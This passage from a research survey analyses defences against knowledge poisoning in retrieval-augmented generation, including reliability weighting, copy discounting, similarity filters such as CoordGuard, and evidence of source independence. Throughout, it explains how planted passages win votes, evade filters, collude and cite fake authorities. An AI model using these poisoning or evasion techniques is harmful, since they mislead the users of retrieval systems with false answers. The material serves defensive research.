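RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were adversaries. A method that judges sources by agreement could withstand this many adversaries because each simulated adversary chose independently among the nine wrong answers, so they rarely agreed. With seven adversaries, the right answer gets an average of 1.5 votes per question and any particular wrong answer about 0.4. The right answer is therefore still the most popular, and RA-RAG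 improves its weights from that starting point.

The experiments did not include sources that colluded or copied. If the seven adversaries had agreed on one wrong answer per question, that answer would have averaged about 3.8 votes. The formulas show how the weights would turn out if all nine sources covered every question and the seven adversaries always gave the same answer, which was false 90% of the time. The adversaries would win every vote, so each would have an estimated reliability of 100% and a weight of 8. The two honest sources would match the winning answer only about 10% of the time, so each would have a weight of −0.1. Repeating the steps would not change these weights.

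If only four of the nine sources colluded, the honest sources would win most of the fact-checking votes, and the colluders' weights would fall close to zero. The colluders would then lose even on questions that only one honest source covered. Reliability weighting therefore helps against a group that has to answer many questions on which honest sources outnumber it.

An attacker who plants pages for one question can avoid this. Suppose three new sites have one planted page each, and two established sites give the correct answer. If the fact-checking set includes the target question, the planted answer wins three to two and each new site gets a perfect record, with a weight of 4. An established site that matched the winners on 49 of 50 questions gets 3.9. Using only the four highest-weighted sources makes the result worse, because three of them are planted and they win by 12 to 3.9. If the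 set doesn't include the target question, the result depends on the default weight for sites with no record.

### The test on real sources

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. To check whether each claim was true, the system searched Google News for 20 results. The researchers compared the system's verdicts with those of the fact-checking site PolitiFact for the politicians, and with their own checks for the X account.

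| Source | Claims | Actual share true | Estimated share true | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but the last column should be compared with a baseline of calling every post true. For the X account, that baseline would have been right 73.8% of the time, so the system gained only about six points. The gain was much larger for Politician B, where the baseline would have been right 60.6% of the time.

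Google News supplied the evidence in this test, and claims that PolitiFact has rated tend to be widely reported. The results therefore show that a system can rate a speaker by checking well-covered claims against the news, but not that it can rate unknown websites by checking them against one another. The researchers warn that specialised topics have few references for cross-checking, and that a reliable account could suddenly publish falsehoods after being hacked.

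### Counting related agents as one vote

Berti-Equille tested copy discounting on groups of AI agents. Many agents are variants of one language model with different instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The method, BP-TD, extends the Dawid-Skene model described in the previous section.

In the simple version of that model, an agent is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. If r is 0.7 and there are four options, each agent that gives an answer multiplies that answer's odds against any other by 0.7/0.1, or 7. Six agents that agree multiply the odds by 7⁶, or about 118,000, which is far too much if all six run on the same language model. BP-TD raises each agent's factor to the power 1/k, where k is the size of its group, so six agents in one group together multiply the odds by 7.

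The first round amounts to a vote in which each agent has a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of agents based on the same model. Suppose six agents based on Llama choose B, while four based on Qwen and one based on Mistral choose A. B wins a plain vote by six to five, but A wins the weighted vote by two to one. If only four of the six Llama agents chose B, they would contribute two-thirds of a vote to it. Later rounds estimate each agent's accuracy from how often it gives probable answers, and use those estimates in the next vote.

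Berti-Equille compared three ways of deciding which agents belong together:

- **Shared base model.** Agents that run on the same underlying model form a group. This requires a reliable record of which model each agent uses.
- **Raw agreement.** The method counts how many other agents usually give the same answer as this one, whether or not it is right. With the default threshold, two agents are related if they agree on at least 75% of questions.
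- **Shared errors.** Agents are related if they often give the same wrong answers. This signal comes closest to the 2009 model, but the method has to use its current estimates to decide which answers are wrong.

Only the third signal has the circularity described in the previous section, because it misses a related group once that group's answers are taken as true. The other two signals don't depend on which answer is currently favored.

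### Results with 13 agents

The main experiment used 13 agents running on five families of small open models. The largest group, six agents based on Llama 3.2, was also the weakest, scoring 43 to 49% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Four agents based on Qwen2.5 scored 76 to 83%, and the other three scored 61 to 63%.

The table shows accuracy on 160 questions from each benchmark (100 for TruthfulQA, which uses popular misconceptions as wrong answers). Only the method in the last row used labelled answers.

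| Method | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 84.7% | 65.0% | 96.9% |
| 2009 model, copy discount only | 57.0% | 86.6% | 55.6% | 96.9% |
| 2009 model, copy discount and accuracy weights | 53.0% | 85.0% | 56.2% | 96.9% |
| BP-TD, shared base model | 71.6% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 97.6% |
| BP-TD, raw agreement | 71.6% | 83.2% | 61.5% | 96.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen on half the questions | 82.3% | 90.5% | 80.1% | 97.6% |

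On MMLU, BP-TD beat majority vote by about nine points, and both versions of the 2009 model did worse than majority vote. BP-TD without its discount did worse still, at 51.3%, because re-estimating accuracy gave the Llama agents credit for agreeing with one another. The Dawid-Skene model matched the most popular Llama answer on 98.8% of questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model did better than majority vote on simulated agents that erred independently, so the agents' dependence on one another probably caused its failure.

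Almost all of BP-TD's gain came from the 1/k weights. With groups based on a shared model, stopping after the first round gave 71.7% on MMLU, almost the same as the full method. The later rounds mainly help rank the agents. BP-TD's ranking closely matched the agents' true accuracy, whereas the Dawid-Skene model tended to put the weakest agents first.

BP-TD's advantage over majority vote was statistically significant on only one benchmark, MMLU. In a run of 10,000 MMLU questions the advantage was smaller, but BP-TD still answered over 300 more questions correctly, scoring 70.7% to majority vote's 67.4%.

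### When the discount does harm

A discount helps only if the agents whose votes it reduces are less accurate than the rest. Berti-Equille tested this on 2,852 combinations of a benchmark and a smaller group drawn from the original 13 agents. When the largest family in a randomly chosen group was not the most accurate, discounting by base model beat majority vote in 98% of cases on MMLU and 87% on ARC. When the largest family was the most accurate, discounting lost in 84% of cases on MMLU and 77% on ARC.

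The pattern did not hold on TruthfulQA, where the discount usually reduced accuracy in both situations, or on SciQ, where it made almost no difference because nearly every agent was right.

Discounting copies can miss a gain in accuracy when the copied agent is good. Berti-Equille took the strongest agent and added ten copies with a tenth of their answers changed to random wrong ones. Majority vote on MMLU rose from 61.2% to 80.8%, because the new votes were mostly right. BP-TD stayed at 71 to 72%, because it treated the copies as part of one group.

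Someone running such a system would need to know which situation applies. Berti-Equille tried two clues that don't need labelled answers: whether the largest family's most popular answer matched that of the other agents, and how often the discount changed the result. On the four benchmarks combined, the clues scored 0.53 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

### What twenty labelled answers can do

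On MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, picking the agent that got the most right on 20 labelled questions gave higher accuracy than every method tested for combining the agents' votes. On MMLU, the chosen agent averaged 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD, and five labelled questions were enough to beat BP-TD.

The labels were much less useful for adjusting the discount. Using ten of them to set the agreement threshold gave 66.9% on MMLU, while a rule that set the threshold without labels gave 71.3%. Tuning the threshold became worthwhile only with about 40 labels. Fixing the known answers inside the model and letting it infer the others made almost no difference.

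### From agents to documents

Both signals that worked for agents are harder to get for documents. Planted pages may share too few claims to measure agreement, and an attacker has a strong incentive to hide who wrote them.

The 1/k weights would work on documents if the operator already knew which ones belonged together. Three planted pages would then share one vote and lose to two honest ones. But with so few honest pages, one grouping error is enough to cancel the benefit. If the operator also mistook the two honest pages for copies of each other, the result would be a tie.

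Choosing the best agent has no close equivalent either, since no single document answers every question. An operator could use labelled questions to find the most reliable publisher, but that publisher may have nothing on the obscure question an attacker chose. The operator also can't tell from ordinary test questions whether discounting would help on that question.

### Telling a model to count each source once

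A simpler approach is to show the model every passage, say which ones share a source, and tell it to count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured whether this brings the model's answer closer to the correct probability.

Researchers gave four models puzzles about a hidden value that was either 0 or 1. Two sources each supplied three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt included the source of every report and how strongly reports from the same source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give.

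By the same calculation, three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if it is 1. Counting each source once is therefore correct only for pure copies and discards evidence in every other case.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were already almost exactly right without the instruction. When the reports were independent, both models followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, which moved their answers about 21 percentage points (root mean square) away from the correct probability. GPT-6 Luna gave the answer the rule required in only 165 of the 744, yet its answers improved slightly on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

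Strong models can evidently discount copies well when told how the sources are related, but nobody supplies that information in a retrieval corpus. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source can change how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing verifies that the evidence came from that source.

Recognising a shared origin may not be enough either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models checking medical claims gave too much credit to repeated evidence from the same clinical trial. One test case used two reports on the same septic shock treatment trial and a third on a separate trial. The first two share a trial registration number, a clear sign of common origin that few web pages provide.

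### Grouping passages before the model sees them

An operator can also apply the discount outside the model by combining related passages into one record. Liu and colleagues tested this with groups of passages they supplied themselves. Their method removes exact copies within a group and joins what remains, so a second page from the same origin can add new details but not another record.

One experiment tested the effect of grouping errors by presenting four 40-word extracts from one document as either one record or four. Splitting them into four records added 10 to 33 points to the probability that a model assigned to the answer they supported. Merging extracts from four separate sources into one record was about as serious an error, lowering the probability by 9 to 32 points.

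Part of this effect came from formatting, because four records also had more headers and labels. When the researchers held the number of records, the labels and the total length constant, all 16 comparisons still went in the same direction, but the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies a similar rule to stored claims, based on how Islamic scholars assess the chain of people who passed down a saying. A weakly supported claim gets a higher grade only if another chain, with a different upstream source and a different model family, also supports it. In eight control tests, including one with a shared source and one with a shared model family, the system correctly left the grade unchanged. It raised grades when two physics textbooks by different authors and publishers agreed. These tests show that the rule works when the provenance labels are right,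 but they don't show what happens when an attacker supplies false ones.

### Has anyone tested a copy discount on a poisoned corpus?

None of these experiments planted copies in a retrieval corpus, inferred their common origin and measured how much discounting them reduced the attack's success. Hwang and colleagues came closest to the retrieval setting, but their false sources acted independently. Berti-Equille included a colluding group, but its members were simulated agents.

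Two other papers propose discounts designed for retrieval. According to Liu and colleagues, Irwan Rahadi's position paper *Counting Copies as Evidence* (2026) proposes estimating where documents came from and reducing the votes of each cluster of copies. *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, as described by Shao and colleagues, discounts documents that overlap across retrieval paths and measures the effect on answers. Such overlap can occur without an attacker.

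Shao and colleagues adapted the second discount to their puzzles and found that it reduced the weight of related reports too much. The formula divides a report's weight by 1 + 2o, where o is its total overlap with the other reports. If three reports come from one source, each has an overlap of 2 and counts for a fifth of a report. Together they count for 0.6, less than a single report alone. If a retrieval system used the formula this way, an attacker could weaken an honest page by copying it. With one exact copy, the two pages together would have two-thirds of the weight the honest page had alone.

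## Can coordinated passages be recognised from how similar they are to each other?

Copy detection needs a history for each source, which three new pages written to answer one question don't have. However, the similarity of their text may reveal them. Each planted passage has to match the question to be retrieved and support the same claim as the others to create agreement. Passages that do both tend to have similar embeddings, so they form a tight group among the retrieved results. A filter can look for that group without knowing who published the passages or which answer is right.

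Li, Guo and Xu compared outlier detection, which looks for passages unlike the rest, with a search for passages that resemble each other. They tested both on Natural Questions, with up to three of the top five passages planted. Filtering outliers by relevance removed all the planted text in 8% of attacks, and filtering isolated passages did so in 17%. Removing a group of closely similar passages that matched the question did so in 73%.

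### Tight groups and isolated passages

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an early filter of this kind. The first stage uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to split the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings. It removes the tighter group unless its passages share too little wording. In the second stage, the reader model writes out information from its training that bears on the question, compares this with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

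The first stage needs at least two planted passages to work. On Natural Questions, its F-measure (here out of 100) was 97.5 when the researchers planted five passages per question, 84.9 when they planted two, and 3.1 when they planted one. With a single planted passage and Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, the attack succeeded on 73% of questions without a defence, 50% with the first stage and 9% with both stages. The second stage draws on the model's own knowledge, and the same model answered 70% of these questions correctly from memory. This stage would probably help less on an obscure question.

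*GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that a planted document resembles the question but not the honest documents. It retrieves ten documents, links them in a graph weighted by similarity, and ranks them with a version of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by their links. Documents that resemble many others rank higher, and the top five go to the language model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on Natural Questions, the best version reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 55.7% to 3.0%.

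That experiment planted one document per question. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that if there were more, a clustering algorithm could merge them first, and they acknowledged that their method assumes planted documents are a minority. A single planted document may well be isolated in the graph, but three can support each other just as unplanted documents do.

Even a single planted document may be close to the honest ones in embedding space. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, found that attacks worked better when the planted documents were closer to the honest ones.

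### How CoordGuard finds a group

Li, Guo and Xu's own filter, CoordGuard, examines the retrieved passages just before the reader sees them:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between every pair of passages, S(i, j), and between each passage and the question, s(i).
2. Multiply each pair's similarity by the lower of its two relevance scores: W(i, j) = S(i, j) × min(s(i), s(j)). Two passages that resemble each other but have little to do with the question get a low value.
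3. Subtract the median of these values, then divide by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that median. The result shows whether a pair is unusually close for this particular question.
4. Link every pair with a result above 1. Passages connected by links, directly or through other passages, form a group.
5. Score each group by multiplying its average similarity, its average relevance and log(1 + the number of passages), and select the group with the highest score.
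6. Remove that group, either always or only if its score exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the operator scores a collection of questions known to be free of planted passages and picks a percentile of the scores. At the 80th percentile, the filter would act on about one in five ordinary questions. Setting the threshold doesn't require examples of attacks or correct answers to the questions.

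Suppose the retriever returns five passages about the museum's opening date. Three planted passages give 1992 and each have a relevance of 0.9. One honest passage gives 1987 and has a relevance of 0.8. The fifth passage is about the new wing and has a relevance of 0.7.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Similarity | Lower relevance | Product | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted passages | 3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 1.43 |
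| Planted and 1987 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.640 | 0 |
| 1987 and new wing | 1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.525 | −0.77 |
| Planted and new wing | 3 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.490 | −1.00 |

The median product is 0.64 and the median absolute deviation is 0.15. Only the planted pairs exceed 1, so CoordGuard links those three passages. With natural logarithms, the group's score is 0.95 × 0.9 × log 4, or about 1.19. Removing the group leaves the two honest passages, and the reader can answer 1987.

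This calculation doesn't use the years. If the three similar passages were sections of the museum's own history page, all giving 1987, the numbers could be the same, and CoordGuard would then remove the best evidence.

### What the filter prevents and what it costs

The main experiment used the four Natural Questions runs described earlier, with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. The table compares two embedding models, e5 and Contriever, and counts attack success on exposed questions only.

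| Filter | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Always remove the group (e5) | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Always remove the group (Contriever) | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| Remove above the 80th percentile (Contriever) | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| Remove above the 90th percentile (Contriever) | 40.5% | 32.4% |
| Remove above the 95th percentile (Contriever) | 44.4% | 33.0% |

Always removing the group with e5 prevented about 70% of the successful attacks, but the system also lost about 40% of its correct answers when nothing was planted. The 80th-percentile threshold prevented about 40% of the successful attacks, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. An operator who expects few attacks would probably choose the threshold.

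The version without a threshold barely distinguishes attacked questions from others. It removed passages on 92% of attacked questions and 90% of the others, taking out about half the passages on average. The normalising step partly explains this. By definition, about half of all pairs are at least one median absolute deviation from the median, and usually some of those are above it, so CoordGuard flags an "unusually close" pair in almost any set of five passages.

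When there is an attack, CoordGuard chooses the right passages to remove. Li, Guo and Xu compared it with other ways of deleting the same number of passages, on the questions where CoordGuard had found a group. Attack success was 13.8% with CoordGuard's choice, 46.9% with random deletion and 57.1% when they deleted the least relevant passages. Choosing the largest group did about as well as the full scoring formula, at 14.4%. But on questions with nothing planted, CoordGuard did more harm than random deletion, leaving accuracy at 19.2% instead of 24.6%, because the group it selects is often the one with the answer.

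Removing the group also reduced attack success in other settings. With the planted passages indexed in the corpus, always removing the group lowered attack success from 51.3% to 17.8%. On HotpotQA it fell from 73.5% to 30.9%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results on Natural Questions. All three readers are small, though, and a stronger model might be misled by fewer of the planted passages even without the removal, or make better use of the genuine passages that remain after it.

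Retrieving more passages makes the filter more destructive. With 20 passages, it removed 15.8 of them on average. Attack success fell to 10.3%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 20.4% without the filter to 12.1% with it.

### Honest passages can form the same pattern

Li, Guo and Xu used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the group's score distinguishes attacked questions from ordinary ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked question scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. Across seven embedding models, the AUC ranged from 0.657 to 0.740. Combining several measurements of the group's shape raised the AUC by at most 0.015.

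An AUC in that range can support a filter that sometimes errs, but not an accusation against a publisher. At one setting, the filter removed passages for 51% of attacked questions and 10% of ordinary ones. If one question in a thousand were under attack, the filter would act on 51 attacked questions and 9,990 ordinary ones out of every 100,000, so only about one removal in 200 would involve an attack. This evidence is too weak to justify deleting those passages from the corpus or blocking their publishers.

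CoordGuard mostly harms honest answers where the attacker also has an advantage. In 80% of the Natural Questions queries where it reduced accuracy, all the supporting evidence came from one honest source, and the filter removed that source's passages as a group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1%, so removing duplicates first would not have prevented the loss. A company manual that covers a rule in three neighbouring sections would be at particular risk.

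Another experiment casts doubt on whether CoordGuard detects coordination. The researchers planted three passages that each supported a different wrong answer. A group still formed on 94.4% of questions, slightly more often than when the passages agreed, and its average score was higher. Li, Guo and Xu conclude that the filter measures how closely passages cluster around the question, not whether they agree. In most of the experiments, the attacker wrote passages that both clustered around the question and agreed on a false answer. On the open web, several honest pages that address a question directly could cluster in the same way.

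### A single planted passage

CoordGuard is weakest when only one planted passage is retrieved. In the controlled test described earlier, the results were:

| Planted passages retrieved | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, group always removed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| Two | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| Three | 57.8% | 8.1% |

CoordGuard prevented more than half of the otherwise successful attacks that used a single planted passage, so Li, Guo and Xu's explanation that a lone planted passage joins no group can't always be true. CoordGuard probably often linked the planted passage to a similar honest passage on the same subject and removed both.

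When the lone passage stays outside the group, the filter can help the attacker. Suppose two honest passages give 1987 in similar words and one planted passage gives 1992. CoordGuard may link the honest pair and remove it, leaving 1992 as the only date. A plain vote would have chosen 1987. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG have the opposite weakness, because they can fail when several planted passages agree. An operator can't choose between the two approaches without knowing how many planted passages the retriever will return.

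### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows how the filter works can try to make the planted passages look less like a group. Li, Guo and Xu tested several such attempts, always removing the group unless stated otherwise:

- Paraphrasing the passages didn't help the attacker. The groups became easier to detect, and attack success was 12.0%.
- Less closely coordinated passages had more effect. They succeeded 29.0% of the time with the filter and 55.0% without it.
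- Selecting candidate passages for their low group scores raised success from 18.0% to 21.9%. Against the 95th-percentile threshold, however, these passages succeeded 50.5% of the time, because many of the groups now scored too low to trigger removal.
- Giving each passage different supporting evidence for the same false answer made the attack stronger against an unprotected reader, raising success from 55.8% to 67.8%. With the filter, success stayed at about 15%, since all the passages were still about the same subject.

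The researchers did not test an attacker who optimises the passages against the whole defended system, so these figures may not be upper limits.

A defence that stops a known attack can fail against one designed to evade it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines three layers: a screen for incoming documents, a ranking by estimated trust, and a vote among three language models. On Natural Questions, the layers together reduced the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. The researchers then attacked their own system with 500 documents designed to pass the first layer, and all of them did. This attack succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% with no defence.

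The other two layers failed together because they worked from the same retrieved documents. The three models agreed up to 96% of the time while the attack succeeded on nearly 99% of questions. A voting rule combined with a similarity filter could fail in the same way, since both depend on what the retriever returns.

### Refilling the empty places

Removing the planted passages usually doesn't lead the reader to the right answer. On questions where the unprotected reader had given the attacker's answer, always removing the group produced the correct answer in only 21.0% of cases. The reader still gave the attacker's answer in 12.2%, gave a third answer in 60.8% and refused to answer in 6.0%.

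Li, Guo and Xu then filled the empty places with relevant passages from further down the keyword search's ranking. The share of correct answers rose to 40.2%, and the attacker's fell to 8.3%. Refilling also helped with ordinary questions where the filter had removed an honest group. Accuracy on these rose from 14.5% to 27.9%, above the 21.9% achieved with no filter.

These results depend on refilling the shortlist with clean passages. The researchers had added the planted passages directly to the shortlist, so the lower ranks could not contain any. A test that indexed the planted passages in the corpus gave about the same share of correct answers, 40.3%. But the filter's benefit disappeared when the researchers forced the removed passages back into the pool used for refilling. Another variant, which kept one passage from the group and refilled from the ordinary ranking, left attack success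 at about 45%. An attacker who plants more passages than the retriever first returns would have others left that could enter the shortlist during refilling.

### Other similarity filters under the same conditions

Li, Guo and Xu re-ran four other filters with their own planted passages and the same reader. *BiRD* (2026) checks whether a forward and a backward ranking of the passages are consistent. In its own ablation test, attack success was 16 to 24% with the two rankings combined, 34 to 53% with the forward ranking alone, and 42 to 52% with the backward ranking alone.

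*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines clustering with a check on meaning. A language model extracts the people, things and relationships mentioned in each document, then compares them with those in a small set of verified documents. A later step checks for contradictions between the retrieved documents and the reader model's existing knowledge.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
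|---|---|---|
| CoordGuard, always removing | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| *BiRD* | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| *GRADA*, no weight on relevance | 24.5% | Not reported |
| *TrustRAG*, both stages | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| *TrustRAG*, first stage only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| *GRADA*, most weight on relevance | 35.2% | Not reported |
| *SeCon-RAG*, as re-implemented | 40.7% | Not reported |

The *GRADA* and *SeCon-RAG* figures come from a single run, in which CoordGuard's rate was 15.3%. *BiRD* did nearly as well as CoordGuard and kept slightly more accuracy. CoordGuard's advantage was clearer when both had to keep clean accuracy at about 30%. Attack success was then 47.9% with *BiRD* and 27 to 30% with CoordGuard.

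The re-implemented *SeCon-RAG* did worst because it split the passages into two clusters and kept the more coherent one. In the museum example, that cluster is the three planted passages, so the reader would see only those. Keeping the more coherent cluster is sensible when errors are scattered, but here the attacker wrote the planted passages to be coherent.

Si and colleagues published a somewhat different method. It removes a document only if the document is packed too tightly in a cluster and also fails the check on meaning, so being in a tight cluster counts against a document. (Their description is inconsistent, because the formula flags documents far from a cluster's centre, while they state that the aim is to remove those too close to it.) The 40.7% is therefore evidence against keeping the most coherent cluster, but not a fair measure of *SeCon-RAG*.

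The *GRADA* comparison has a similar problem. Li, Guo and Xu combined the graph score with each passage's relevance to the question, and got worse results the more weight they gave to relevance. The version that performed best in Zheng and colleagues' experiments instead subtracts relevance, to penalise passages that imitate the question.

*TrustRAG* also did much worse than in its original tests, where its two stages together let through 1% of attacks on Natural Questions with three planted passages and Llama 3.1 8B. The different questions probably explain much of the gap. Li, Guo and Xu's reader could answer only about 16% of their questions from memory, compared with 70% for Llama in Zhou and colleagues' test. The second stage therefore had much less reliable knowledge to compare with the planted passages, and adding this stage reduced clean accuracy from 29.9% to 21.7%.

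Each of these filters, including CoordGuard, outperformed its rivals in tests run by its own developers. Li, Guo and Xu tested the filters against the same attack, which makes their comparison better than most, but they also chose the attack and re-implemented the rival filters. An independent test with the original code would be more convincing.

### Scanning the whole corpus

All of these experiments filtered passages retrieved for a question. *CleanBase* (2026) instead searches the entire knowledge base in advance for groups of very similar documents. This suits a system that stores knowledge entries, because it can find planted copies before anyone asks the question they target. It can also find copies that a single search would miss because it returns only some of the group, and it doesn't delay answers.

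In its averaged results for nine attack settings, attacks succeeded 40 to 85% of the time without a defence. *CleanBase* reduced the success rate to below 12% in eight settings and to 29.5% in the other. *TrustRAG* kept it at or below 11% in all nine, but *CleanBase* had the lower rate in six.

A scan of the corpus isn't tied to a question, so it can't use relevance to rule out groups of very similar passages on unrelated subjects. Honest collections contain many such groups, such as successive editions of a manual, news agency reports reprinted by several papers, and product pages built from one template. Searching for similar passages also can't reveal a document that was planted alone. And the scan misses text that reaches the reader without being stored in the corpus, such as a page from a live web search.

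## What evidence of independence is costly to fake?

An attacker writes every planted passage and can change anything in it with almost no effort. Evidence of independence is more useful if faking it takes extra money or effort for each additional source. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, explains why this matters. In these networks, computers work together although their owners don't know each other. A network may store a file on several computers so that one hostile machine can't destroy it. This protection fails if one party poses as several machines and ends up holding every copy. Douceur called this a Sybil attack, and Lee and Kim later applied the name to reworded planted passages.

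### Why each identity needs a cost

If no trusted authority certifies who is who, a computer can test newcomers itself or let existing members vouch for them. The only direct test is to demand something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as at least ten members.
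- If the tests happen at different times, one attacker can pass as any number of members by reusing the same resources for each test.
- If q accepted members can vouch for a new one, q colluding members can admit any number of false ones.
- If honest members don't coordinate their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can gain one identity for every q honest members. With 100 honest members and q = 5, that is 20 identities.

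Vouching has the same weakness as a storage-time check that lets accepted copies support later ones.

An attacker can add another document for almost nothing, another account for very little, and another domain name for a registration fee. Xu and colleagues observe that defences that combine passages often assume the malicious ones are a bounded minority. Nothing enforces that bound if one party can keep adding sources.

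Douceur concluded that large networks need some authority to establish identity, though the authority may be implicit. For example, one storage network identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the bodies that allocate those addresses. A change in how they did so could have undermined the network. Similarly, a system that counts each domain as a separate publisher relies on domain registrars, who will sell many names to one buyer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this.

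Limiting each publisher to one vote, as RA-RAG does for each source, forces an attacker to add publishers instead of pages. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to create a convincing new publisher. The limit also disadvantages honest users, because everyone who posts on the same forum shares one vote if the forum counts as the publisher.

Even a perfect system of identity would solve only part of the problem, because separate publishers can still share one origin.

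### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists six signs that two documents might be independent. There seems to be no good survey of how often retrieval corpora record these signs, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Evidence | Cheapest way to fake it | What a corpus usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Different authenticated publishers | Create another key or account | A web address, seldom a signature |
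| Different owners and hosts | Register under another name with another company | Neither, unless someone looks them up |
| Long-established sources | Prepare many sites at once, or take over an old one | Sometimes the date of first collection |
| Different publication times | Spread out the posts, or print false dates | Usually the publisher's own date |
| Citations to different origins | Invent the citations | Whatever the author chose to cite |
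| Separate access to the fact | Corrupt a registry or measurement, or recruit a witness | Seldom more than the author's claim |

### Signatures and ownership

A digital signature can show who published a document. C2PA, a standard for labelling digital media, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and editing history. A valid signature links the record to a particular key and shows that nobody has altered the record since, but it does not certify that the record is true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. The paper also describes attacks that strip the record and attach a new one with different claims. *Beyond the Document* (2026) also distinguishes authenticating a statement from establishing the facts behind it.

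Signatures make it hard to impersonate an established publisher, because the attacker would need that publisher's key. Documents signed with the same key almost certainly have the same publisher, but two different keys are very weak evidence of two publishers, because anyone can generate a new key and invent a publisher to go with it. A signature also doesn't show how the publisher learned the fact, so six newspapers could each validly sign a copy of the same agency report.

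Similarly, ownership records that show a shared owner are a good reason to group two sites, but different names may only mean that the owner took some trouble to hide. Linking the Pravda network's sites to one web company took an investigation by a French government agency. Shared hosting is weaker evidence of a connection, since large hosting companies serve many unrelated customers.

*Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a page's ownership, sponsorship and redirects before a model sees it. A reviewer rates, from 0 to 1, the publisher's stake in the question, how strongly the page takes a side, how poorly it discloses the stake, and how independent it appears. The page's score is the fourth root of the product of these ratings. A page that fully discloses its stake therefore scores 0, and a page scores close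 to 1 only if it hides a large stake, takes a side strongly and appears independent.

In a pilot with 200 web pages, reviewers could score 186, and 72 of those scored at least 0.5. The average score was 0.48 for product recommendations and 0.25 for health, finance and similar subjects. Only one person rated each page, and Zhou, Qian and colleagues did not test whether the scores improve answers. A high score doesn't mean that a page is false. For an agreement check, the most useful part of the proposal may be that it sends a page with unclear provenance to a reviewer instead of passing it as independent.

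### Age and publication times

An attacker can't quickly create a site with ten years of archived pages. But a hundred sites can age at the same time as one, so adding more sites doesn't lengthen the wait. The attacker would have to fill them with plausible material, which language models have made easy to produce. The attacker can also avoid the wait by buying or breaking into an old site.

Age is better evidence when it is the age of the claim itself. If an archive captured a page containing the claim before the suspected origin appeared, that page cannot have copied the claim from that origin. The Wikipedia editor who asked for a source from before 2008 applied this test to the Brazilian aardvark. The test can rule out one origin, but two old pages might both have copied something older.

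Publication times are easier to manipulate. Six pages that appear within an hour may come from one party or from six reporters at the same event. An attacker can avoid suspicion by publishing one page a week. Even the system's own record of when it first collected each page shows only the order in which it found them.

### Citations and access to the fact

Citations are most useful when they reveal a shared origin. Claude could recognise that several Russian reports about a captured village had one origin because they all cited the Defence Ministry. Honest publishers often name their source, but an attacker can leave it out.

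An attacker can also cite several sources that don't exist. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack in which one planted document supports its false claim by citing supposedly independent authorities. A reader who counted those authorities would think several sources supported the claim, when it came from one author. A citation should add support only after the system has found the cited work and confirmed that it makes the claim.

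The best evidence that sources are independent is that each had its own access to the fact. Suppose a council inspected a museum before it opened, and a reporter attended the opening. Each could get the opening date wrong, but a mistake in the council's file would not cause one in the reporter's notes. To fake both records, an attacker would have to corrupt the file and deceive or recruit the reporter.

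A system has to confirm this access outside the document, because anyone can write "according to council records". It also has to check that the two routes are separate. If the council copied the date from the museum's website, its file adds nothing to the museum's account. Some registries publish what organisations report about themselves, so filling in a form may be enough to get a false statement published there.

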